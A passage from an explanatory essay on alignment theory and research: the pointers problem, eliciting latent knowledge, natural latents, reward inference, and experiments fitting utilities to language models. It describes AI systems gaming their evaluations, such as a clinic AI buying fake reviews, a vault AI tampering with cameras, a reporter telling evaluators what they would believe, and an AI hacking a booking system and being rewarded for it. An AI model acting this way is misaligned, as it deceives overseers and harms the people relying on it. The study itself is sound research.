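De Blanc could assume that a programmer had written down a utility function over an explicit model. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that for human values, even the function's inputs are hard to specify. He models a person as an expected utility maximiser whose utility depends mostly on latent variables, which the person infers but doesn't observe directly. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are latent because the eyes and ears supply only light and sound.

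The inputs to a person's values seem to be whatever in the world corresponds to the items in that person's model of it. They can't be the person's own estimates, because people want their values to be satisfied in fact, not just to believe that they are. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. The inputs also can't be complete physical states of the world, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Some items in a person's model correspond to nothing in the world, as in Wentworth's example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts.

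If an AI serving such a person plans with the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, but if it plans with a better one, the person's utility may be undefined. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to a given latent variable, and what "correspond" means.

Optimising the person's estimate doesn't solve the problem. If the clinic's AI scores each month by how probable the manager would think good care was, it can offer vouchers for good ratings and score 0.94 however the staff treat patients. In Wentworth's version, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice massacres that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that the person wants massacres kept out of the news. It could ask the person to rank its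 actions instead, but few people could foresee all the effects, and some actions wouldn't fit the person's model of the world, just as genetic engineering would have meant little to a premodern thinker.

In 2021 Abram Demski separated several related problems. One is that nobody can evaluate an entire world, so it is unclear what a more precise version of a person's values would be. Another is how to give an AI the goal of serving human goals without first describing them, and without giving it an incentive to change people's goals into easier ones. Demski illustrated the mismatch in terms with depression. Many psychologists think depression is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another rather than a single underlying condition. Suppose an AI models it this way, and people can't follow the details but want to be rid of "depression". The AI shouldn't aim to convince them that it has cured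 depression, and it shouldn't adopt their simpler model either, because that would make it worse at helping.

Wentworth had suggested looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objected that there may be no good one, and asked what people could accept instead. A patient may believe that an outstanding psychiatrist judges depression better than she does. People could similarly come to believe that an AI's estimates track the things they care about more closely than their own estimates do. Demski proposed that the AI should maximise human values using models that people believe are better in this way, an idea close to his policy alignment. The AI would then gain nothing by bringing people's estimates into line with its own. But the proposal relies on people trusting the right systems, and an AI that was good at winning trust could meet this condition without deserving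 to.

Demski also considered a harder version of the ghost example, in which a person's reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives all involve the happiness of ancestral ghosts. If the person learned that there were no ghosts, they would eventually settle on a new outlook, but they might not trust that outlook now. An AI that predicted and served it might therefore serve the wrong values. One commenter thought the person's values were unlikely to collapse in this way, since few of them really depend on ghosts and the person would still protect their family. That seems right about ghosts, but Demski's point was about beliefs that much else depends on.

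### The reporter and the vault

In other cases the AI's model does contain what the person wants to know, but it is hard to extract. Christiano, Cotra and Xu, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), consider an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the cameras will show and chooses actions that lead to good footage. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, so the footage could look perfect after a theft. The AI's predictor may have represented the tampering, and the problem is to train a reporter, a component that answers questions about what the predictor has represented.

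People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they can check, and two very different reporters would answer all of these correctly. A direct translator translates what the predictor's internal state implies into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would conclude. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool people, and the trainers can't grade those answers correctly.

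Suppose the clinic's AI sees an invoice from a firm that writes favourable reviews, and the manager asks whether patients were well looked after. A translator would report that the good ratings are fake, but a simulator would say yes because the manager would believe the ratings. A translator still needs some interpretation of the predictor's internal state, and training on people's answers favours whichever interpretation makes those answers true.

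*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to state the problem. In its example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and has to say whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the AI's training utility. An AI may know more than its developers even if both receive the same data. For example, a drone can send its operator all its laser range readings, but the operator may be unable to interpret them.

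Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest if it reports its own beliefs, whether or not these are true. They show that correct feedback can sometimes give an agent an incentive to be honest. But they prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. An agent that gives the answers its evaluators would mark as true scores as well as any agent can, both in training and after circumstances change. A strategy that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may therefore produce this one.

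The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. It concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the network itself.

### Concepts that different minds share

A direct translator is possible only if the predictor's model contains something that matches the human concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives some reasons to hope that it does. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the possible meanings before hearing it. Researchers find human-recognisable concepts inside neural networks and can often merge separate networks, which suggests that networks represent things in similar ways.

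Wentworth and Lorell asked when this kind of match is guaranteed. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once one knows $\Lambda^A$, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone determines $\Lambda^A$, and so does $X_2$.

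The temperature of a gas in a sealed container approximately meets both conditions. One can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk provide almost no information about a distant chunk.

If Alice's variable $\Lambda^A$ is a natural latent and Bob's variable $\Lambda^B$ satisfies mediation, then $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$. Mediation means that $\Lambda^B$ captures all the information that the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. Alice can work out $\Lambda^A$ from either observable alone, so $\Lambda^A$ is part of that shared information and $\Lambda^B$ must contain it.

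No weaker condition gives the guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his variable, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. If Alice's variable has to be a function of every variable Bob could choose, it must be a function of $X_1$. By the same argument it must also be a function of $X_2$, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

The clinic's AI does what Bob does here, since it uses the patients' rating to explain the relatives'. The manager's concept of good care satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because one rating still leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about a fact that carries 1 bit. The theorem allows for approximation, and Bob's variable then determines Alice's to within

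$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

bits, where the two terms measure how far the conditions fail. Twice 0.72 is more than the whole bit, so nothing guarantees that the AI has her concept.

More evidence would help. If the clinic collected nine ratings from patients and nine from relatives, each independently right 80% of the time, either set alone would leave only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether care is good. Any model that fully explained the link between the two sets would then leave at most 0.17 bits. But this holds only if nothing except care links the ratings. If a charming receptionist raises all of them, other models must contain a concept that mixes care and charm.

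A 2026 result extends the theory to looser concepts. It replaces redundancy with a weaker condition, that given either observable, the other adds no information about the latent. Wentworth and Lorell had conjectured that whenever such a latent approximately exists, so does one that meets the stricter condition, with comparable error. They announced a proof in 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in it. A year later Lorell used language models to prove a version in Lean, in which the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771. Others soon lowered this bound to 96. The smallest factor that works is at least 1.948 and may be close to 2. With a factor of 96, an error of 0.01 bits could still grow to 0.96 bits.

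The translation theorem assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about the observables, so it doesn't directly cover the manager and her helper, whose forecasts for the flu season are 0.3 and 0.8. The evidence that concepts converge in practice is also limited because current AI systems all learn from text and photographs that people made. Some of the similarity may come from this shared material, in which case a system trained on very different data could have less in common with people.

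It is also unclear whether the concepts that matter most for alignment are natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) points out that Wentworth and Lorell mostly use examples such as gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and very rarely "friendship" or "goodness". It proposes test cases that include monogamy and consciousness. A reader doubted that even "chair" is a natural latent, because what unites stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats is that one person can sit on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, worries that an AI might share no reflective concepts with humans.

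Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is an alternative to natural latents. It also describes conditions under which two agents would use the same latent variables. Demski wrote *Condensation* (2025) to popularise the theory.

Even with a proof that an AI has her concept of good care, the manager would not know where in the AI to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who share natural latents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

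## Can utilities and beliefs be inferred from behaviour?

Even if the clinic manager and her AI describe the world in the same terms, comparing their utility functions requires knowing what those functions are. The obvious evidence is behaviour. The AI can watch the manager, and an auditor can watch the AI.

Observed behaviour can never rule out a constant reward function, because every policy is optimal for it. Even if an observer excludes constant rewards by assumption, many other reward functions fit the behaviour.

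### Planners and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act optimally apart from random noise, but people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns. One is a reward function $R$. The other is a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer who knows the person's whole policy $\pi$ looks for a pair with

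$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function is compatible with the policy $\pi$, because a planner could produce $\pi$ whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. The table shows four explanations of why the manager orders A.

| Planner | Reward for A, B, C | An AI that adopted this reward would order |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 6, 3, 2 | A |
| Picks the lowest reward | −6, −3, −2 | C |
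| Picks the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | A |
| Always does what she does | 0, 0, 0 | Anything |

In the second row, the manager is perfectly perverse and always does the opposite of what she wants. This predicts her behaviour in every situation as well as the first row does, although it sounds absurd. Asking her what she wants doesn't help, because her answers are part of her policy too, and a perverse person would give perverse answers.

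Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the last two rows take only a few extra lines of code to construct from the policy, so they are among the simplest. The perverse pair differs from the first pair by two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can't reliably separate those two either.

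A realistic pair is probably more complex than the pairs in the last two rows, because it must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic pair is more complex but don't prove it. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that describes the realistic pair in a single character. Their proofs assume a language in which operations such as double negation are short, as in ordinary languages.

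The same problem arises with much simpler agents. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one of two buttons until an outsider presses a third button, X. It then switches to the other button, and switches back if the outsider presses X again. The agent may want to press the first button and malfunction when X is pressed, it may want to press the second and be in error until X corrects it, or X may change what it wants.

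People constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. For example, one might assume that people have simple goals and are fairly good at achieving them. That would exclude the perverse planner, but it could also lead us to mistake means for ends. If someone saves for many different reasons, their behaviour also fits the simple goal of having money.

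The causal test of intention doesn't avoid the problem, because its main theorem assumes an optimal agent, and a perverse agent is not optimal.

### Trading beliefs against desires

An observer may be unable to separate what an agent wants from what it believes, even if the observer assumes the agent is perfectly rational. The clinic's helper orders B because it puts the chance of a bad season at 0.8. The gambler also orders B, but it accepts the manager's forecast of 0.3 and values order A at only 2. Both prefer B to A and A to C.

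In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, some differences in beliefs and utilities never show up in any choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Jeffrey assigned both probabilities and utilities to propositions, including propositions about what the agent does. A proposition's utility is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each would be if the proposition were true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, they can be represented by a probability function and a utility function. But unless the preferences are unbounded, there may be many such pairs of functions, and these can differ even in which of two propositions is more likely.

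Let $P(E)$ be the probability of an event $E$ and $V(E)$ its utility, on a scale where the average over all possibilities is 0. For a small enough constant $c$, define

$$P'(E) = P(E)\,\big(1 + c\,V(E)\big), \qquad V'(E) = \frac{V(E)}{1 + c\,V(E)}$$

The product of probability and utility is the same in both versions, so an event's utility is still the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its parts. $V'$ also increases with $V$, so both versions rank all events in the same order.

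Abram Demski gives a small example in *probability is real and value is complex*. Someone must choose between a left and a right path without knowing whether they are in Left World or Right World. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right one to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left one to a swamp. The last two columns apply the formulas with $c = 0.5$.

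| Event | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Right path in Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Left path in Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right path in Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Left path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.22 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.4375 | −0.29 |

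Both versions recommend the left path. In the original version, the person thinks the two worlds equally likely whichever path they take. In the new one, they think Left World has a probability of 0.67 if they go left and 0.29 if they go right. Demski, who uses a slightly different transformation, agrees that such correlations are peculiar. Rejecting the new version because taking a path doesn't change which world one is in requires an assumption about the person's beliefs that their choices here don't reveal.

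Demski's other example, in *Policy Alignment*, is an agent that wants to maximise love and can only assign zero utility to a universe where love isn't real. The agent seems to ignore evidence that love isn't real. This could be because it doesn't care what happens in such a universe, or because it considers such a universe extremely unlikely. Both explanations predict the same actions.

Leonard Savage's older theory yields a unique probability function, but it requires people to have preferences about impossible combinations, such as drinking lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. Demski considers this cheating. Jeffrey's theory can also yield a unique function if we add conditions on which propositions the person thinks more likely, but these conditions concern beliefs directly rather than preferences.

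This is a serious problem for definitions that compare utilities alone. The two utility columns in the table are not positive affine transformations of each other. If the manager had the original beliefs and utilities and her AI had the new ones, they would never disagree about which of two events was better, yet the AI would be misaligned under affine equivalence. With the four outcomes weighted equally, the individual alignment score of Sourbut and colleagues would be 0.87 instead of 1. Two utility functions can therefore be compared only once the probabilities that go with each are settled. Demski's policy alignment avoids the problem by using a person's probabilities and utilities together.

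### What inverse reinforcement learning recovers

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids both problems by making assumptions. It usually assumes that the person's beliefs about the environment are known, and it adopts a behavioural model, which specifies how a reward function leads to a policy. Skalse and Abate worked out what remains ambiguous under the three most common behavioural models.

If people always act optimally, their behaviour shows which actions are best but usually not how the others rank. Occasional mistakes provide more information. Suppose the manager chooses each order with probability proportional to $e^{u}$, where $u$ is its expected utility. With utilities of 6, 3 and 2, she orders A 93.6% of the time, B 4.7% and C 1.7%. The natural logarithm of 93.6/4.7 is about 3, the difference between the utilities of A and B. For this model and a similar one, Skalse and Abate proved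 that the person's policy determines how the true reward function ranks all policies in the same environment.

This guarantee doesn't carry over to a new environment. Suppose one reward function assigns order B 710 in a bad season and −300 in a mild one, while another assigns it −690 and 300. If the chance of a bad season is 0.3, both give B an average of 3, as the manager's own does, so all three predict the same behaviour. If the chance rises to 0.31, B is worth 13.1 under the first and −6.9 under the second. Skalse and Abate proved that after any change in how the environment works, however small, the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour include some that are as far apart as their distance measure allows. Changing the discount factor usually has the same effect. An observer could reject such extreme rewards as implausible, but that requires a further assumption that can't be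 inferred from the behaviour.

Wrong assumptions about rationality also distort the inferred reward. If the manager keeps forgetting to reorder gloves, an observer who allows only for random mistakes will conclude that she doesn't much want gloves. Similarly, someone who values next year's rewards at 0.8 of this year's will take 10 now over 12 next year. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 will conclude that next year's reward is worth at most about 10.5 to them.

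Skalse and Abate also asked which errors in the assumed model of behaviour are harmless. If the model assumes that people always act optimally, no error is harmless. If it assumes that people make occasional mistakes, and the aim is to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless error is a wrong estimate of how noisy people are. If the aim is only to find the best policy, this second model works as long as people take the best actions most often. In a separate paper, they conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

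An observer can also be wrong about what the person has seen. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind gives a hypothetical example in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. A user asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant, and the AI hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees only that there is a reservation and gives a thumbs up, so training rewards the hack.

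### Watching an agent in several environments

Observing the same person in more environments narrows the set of candidate reward functions. If an observer also sees the manager order A when the chance of a bad season is 0.29 and when it is 0.31, both extreme reward functions are ruled out, because one predicts order B at 0.31 and the other predicts it at 0.29. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that observing optimal behaviour under all possible dynamics removes this kind of ambiguity. But it doesn't remove the ambiguity about planners, because the perverse planner with the opposite reward makes the same predictions as the sensible pair in every environment.

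One can also assume that the utility function is known and ask what the agent must know about the world. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that if an agent has low regret across enough changes in its environment, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's choices. The agent must therefore have learned such a model, at least in the sense that its policy contains the information needed to reconstruct it.

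Suppose an experimenter runs the clinic's helper in a simulation, forcing the season to be mild with probability $q$ and leaving it alone otherwise. The helper then puts the chance of a bad season at $0.8(1-q)$. It switches from order B to order A when this chance falls below 0.6, which happens at $q = 0.25$. From the switch, the experimenter calculates the helper's forecast without intervention, 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. The theorem assumes a nearly optimal agent, so the recovered probabilities are close to the true ones. If the agent is mistaken, the experimenter recovers the forecast it acts on instead.

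If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.5, it could switch at any forecast between 0.55 and 0.65, and the experimenter's estimate would be between 0.74 and 0.87. For small regrets, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The observer knows the agent's utility function. An experimenter who mistook the helper for the gambler, which switches at 0.2, would calculate a forecast of 0.27.
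- The decision doesn't influence the other variables that affect utility. An order of vaccines that made the flu season milder would break this assumption.
- The best decision depends on those variables. The score-seeker orders C in any season, so its choices reveal nothing about influenza.
- The agent does well under every mixture of interventions on individual variables, so it has to find out about each change and adapt to it.

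The theorem also excludes rare cases in which the numbers in the environment happen to cancel out exactly.

An experimenter who doesn't know an agent's utilities might be able to measure them first. If the experimenter sets the chance of a bad season to a series of known values, the helper switches to B at 0.6 and the gambler at 0.2. This distinguishes the two agents even though they placed the same order, but only if each agent believes the stated chances and maximises expected utility.

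*General Agents Need World Models* (Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt, 2025) extended the approach to agents that take many steps and change their environment. Its theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from any other, where the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. It also assumes that for any goal made up of at most $n$ successive steps, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

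An observer can learn what such an agent knows by offering it either-or goals. Suppose a supplier answers a request on time with probability 0.75. The observer asks the AI to send 100 requests and to aim either for at most $k$ answers on time or for more than $k$, showing by its first action which it has chosen. A competent AI aims for more than $k$ when $k$ is low and for at most $k$ when $k$ is high. It switches at about 75, so the observer estimates the probability at 0.75. For a true probability $p$, the error is at most

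$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error is at most about 0.05 when $n = 201$, which is enough for 100 requests, and $\delta = 0.1$. The bound is smaller for agents that can handle longer goals. An agent that optimises only its next step need not reveal these probabilities at all.

In this method, the observer has to give the agent its goals. If a helper and a score-seeker were equally good at pursuing those goals, their behaviour would reveal equally accurate models of the supplier, but the observer still wouldn't know what either would order for the clinic if left to itself.

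## Do trained neural networks have what these definitions require?

The clinic's score-seeker wants a high supplier score because whoever made up the example decided that it should. Nobody writes down what a trained neural network wants, and a network may not want anything in the sense that the definitions assume. Between them, the definitions need four things:

- One decision-maker, so that it is clear whose choices and aims are in question.
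- A utility function that stays much the same from one situation to the next and guides what the system does.
- Beliefs that an observer can separate from the utilities.
- Room to intervene, which means that an experimenter can change the system's circumstances and see whether its behaviour changes.

Measuring regret requires little more than the system's choices. But comparing utility functions makes sense only if the system has one, and the behavioural test of intention requires interventions. Most of the evidence so far on whether trained networks meet these requirements comes from large language models.

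### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers put each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each one. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers, assuming that the utility of an outcome $x$ varies randomly around an average $m_x$ with variance $v_x$. The model's chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

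$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the average for $x$ is 1 higher than for $y$ and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

Larger models gave more coherent answers. If a model answered at random, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. For the largest models the rate was below 1%, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better than they predicted small models' choices.

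Utilities for guaranteed outcomes needn't apply to gambles, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. As models got larger, the utility of a lottery came closer to the expected utility of its prizes. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

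Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Some of these values are disturbing. In the utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

There is some theoretical reason to expect more advanced systems to be more coherent, because an agent with cyclical preferences can lose things it values. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues that this creates some pressure towards coherence, but doesn't show that an advanced AI must be coherent or have goals. Even if a model's answers are coherent, it could have learned to rank outcomes consistently from the human opinions in its training data, without being motivated by any of those outcomes.

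### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder

An agent with a utility function should put more effort into getting what it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven language models. They first fitted utilities using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a plain-language account of the experiment, describes the rankings as mostly sensible. For example, models preferred saving more lives to fewer, and elephants to cockroaches.

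The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. According to the prompt, each piece was a competition entry, and if it won, a sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a named nationality from terminal illness. Each model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which did not see the promised outcomes, judged which version was better.

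| What the first version's prompt had | What the second version's prompt had | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks highly | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| A plea to make a serious effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| A harmful cause as the prize | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

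The preferred outcome made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea for effort produced a clear improvement in 25 of them, so the models had not already been doing their best, and the judges could recognise better work. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essays.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and an agent has no reason to work for a prize it thinks is fictional. Harmful causes made their writing worse, so they did respond to what the prompt promised. But developers had probably trained models to avoid the causes Zhou and Ackerman picked, so this result may reflect a trained reaction to harmful text and doesn't entirely rule out disbelief. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the latest frontier models.

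Other experiments found some link between preferences and behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can't strategically pursue bad goals unless its preferences influence what it does. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary of the paper, models' preferences showed in their advice about donations and in what they refused to do, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a multi-step task earns a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives the donation.

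*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about preferences with their choices in strategic games. The answers suggested more concern for other people and the environment, while the choices more strongly favoured the model's own payoff. Yet preferences fitted to choices in one game helped predict choices in another. A fitted utility function seems to predict similar choices well and other behaviour unevenly. Anyone comparing a model's utility function with the manager's therefore has to decide which behaviour to fit it to, and for a clinic that should be actual orders.

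### Choices that the models had to carry out

When a model is only asked what it would prefer, its answer has no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. Some choices were between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 40 words or 80. Others were between two questions to answer or two pieces of professional work.

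The models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. As in Mazeika and colleagues' experiments, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences. For the choices between questions, the correlation between capability and cycle rate was −0.67.

Some of the models, however, chose largely by the order of the options. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the professional task listed first, with odds of about 257 to 1. Models that reasoned before answering usually had smaller position biases. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and was −0.25 for professional tasks, which could easily be chance.

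Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, because cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is fair if the aim is to measure coherence. The cause matters more if the aim is to find a utility function, because averaging over both orders removes order bias from the fitted utilities but not from the model's next choice.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar mixture. They gave 12 models choices between investments, each with an expected return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ in percent, and fitted the utility

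$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, with $\beta$ between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose investment X returns 8% with a standard deviation of 10%, and Y returns 14% with a standard deviation of 30%. At the lowest $\beta$, X is worth 7.5 and Y 10.7, so the model should choose Y. At the highest, X is worth 6.2 and Y only 1.9. A client who delegated the decision without mentioning risk would get a different portfolio depending on the model.

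The models almost always preferred an investment that was better on both counts, and their rankings rarely formed cycles. But when the two investments were identical, most models strongly favoured one position. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse also changed the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other, which shouldn't happen if each investment has a fixed utility and the noise follows the standard model. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences isn't, so the instability matters mainly when two options are nearly equal.

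They also fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards two chosen values of $\beta$, and its choices matched the targets closely. A developer can thus train a network to choose according to a simple utility function, at least for choices like these.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) were more sceptical in *Beyond Mimicry*. They had models play a game in which picking 3 earned the most points but carried a penalty, such as deletion or less computing power, whose severity ranged from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 earned free time. Across 48 combinations of a model with a penalty or reward, they found what they considered coherent preferences in only 5, and no trade-off in 26.

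The 26 are weak evidence against a utility function. The prompt told the models that their goal was to get the most points, and a model that picks 3 at every severity behaves exactly like an agent that cares only about points. Unstable switching as the severity rises is better evidence against one, and Mikaelson and colleagues found it in 45.8% of the combinations.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

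An observer needs to know an agent's beliefs to work out its utilities. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn models' beliefs by asking for them. They gave four model configurations short medical cases. In one session they asked for the probability of an illness, and in another they asked the model to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. From the probabilities and decisions, they estimated how heavily the model weighed a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral against one another.

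Suppose a model assigns illness a probability of 0.2 and diagnoses it anyway. The expected loss from diagnosing is 0.8 times the loss from a false alarm, while the expected loss from ruling the illness out is 0.2 times the loss from a miss. The diagnosis therefore makes sense only if a miss is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability were 0.5, the same diagnosis would imply only that a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm.

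The models' decisions matched the estimated costs and stated probabilities in 61% to 82% of cases. When asked what costs they were using, the models gave answers that explained only 24% to 60% of the decisions. A manager who wants to know how her AI weighs a shortage against waste would learn more by studying its orders than by asking it.

Stating the probability in the prompt raised consistency to between 85% and 100%, but the medical models then also acted as if deferring had become more costly. By contrast, if the manager persuaded the clinic's helper that the chance of a bad season was 0.3, the helper would switch from order B to order A and its utilities would stay the same. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the correct probabilities would improve each set of decisions. Their predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements when they assumed fixed costs, and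 0.75 when they used the changed costs.

Beliefs and preferences are therefore useful for describing a model's decisions under one prompt, but they don't behave like parts that an experimenter can adjust separately. This complicates definitions that compare only utilities, because a difference in the text given to a system can look like a difference in its preferences. The estimates were fairly robust, as adding noise that moved the stated probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratios by at most 2.5%.

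### What training rewards and what a network pursues

Looking up the objective that developers trained a network on doesn't reliably identify the network's goal, because training only uses the objective to adjust the network. The CoinRun agents, for example, were rewarded for coins but learned to run to the end of the level.

Alex Turner made the general argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever computations led to the act, and those were probably about rubbish and bins. The robot may come to care about tidying up, or about something that accompanied it, without caring about the reward. Likewise, training the clinic's AI on the supplier score may produce an AI that seeks a high score, or one that favours a certain brand because that brand used to score well. The developer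 can't tell which from the training objective.

Other alignment researchers have replied to this argument that the training objective still provides a good deal of information about how a network will behave. Given enough time, training corrects behaviour that earns a low reward, and a network that does well across many training environments will probably do well in some new ones. They also think training could produce a network that reasons explicitly about how to get a high reward, or one that pursues no goals at all. Both sides can accept that developers have to find out which kind of network their training produced.

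*is strong coherence anti natural* goes further and argues that intelligent systems in general run computations that worked well in the past and are triggered by particular contexts, rather than maximising one fixed utility function. This would explain why preferences in one kind of experiment carry over so unevenly to another. It fits less well with the finding that larger models are more coherent, though a system could run many such computations and still give consistent answers to one type of question.

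Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences inside networks by training linear probes to predict the fitted utility of each outcome. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes' estimates accounted for choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

However, a probe can predict a model's choices without tracking its preferences. If the model usually chooses mathematics problems, for example, the probe only needs to recognise mathematics. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* proposes changing the context so that the model prefers different tasks. A probe that tracks the model's preferences should still predict its choices, while one that only detects the subject should fail.

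Even a probe that passes this test only predicts which task a model will pick, whereas the definitions require a goal that guides the model's behaviour in general. For small networks trained on one of two tasks, Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers could not identify from the weights which task a network had learned.

### Tests that a model recognises

Neural networks are well suited to intervention in one respect, because an experimenter can run the same network thousands of times, change one sentence of the prompt, and compare the results. The comparison is informative only if the network treats the changed situation as real. For example, a score-seeker that treats the clinic's promise not to fine anyone as a likely trap will keep ordering A.

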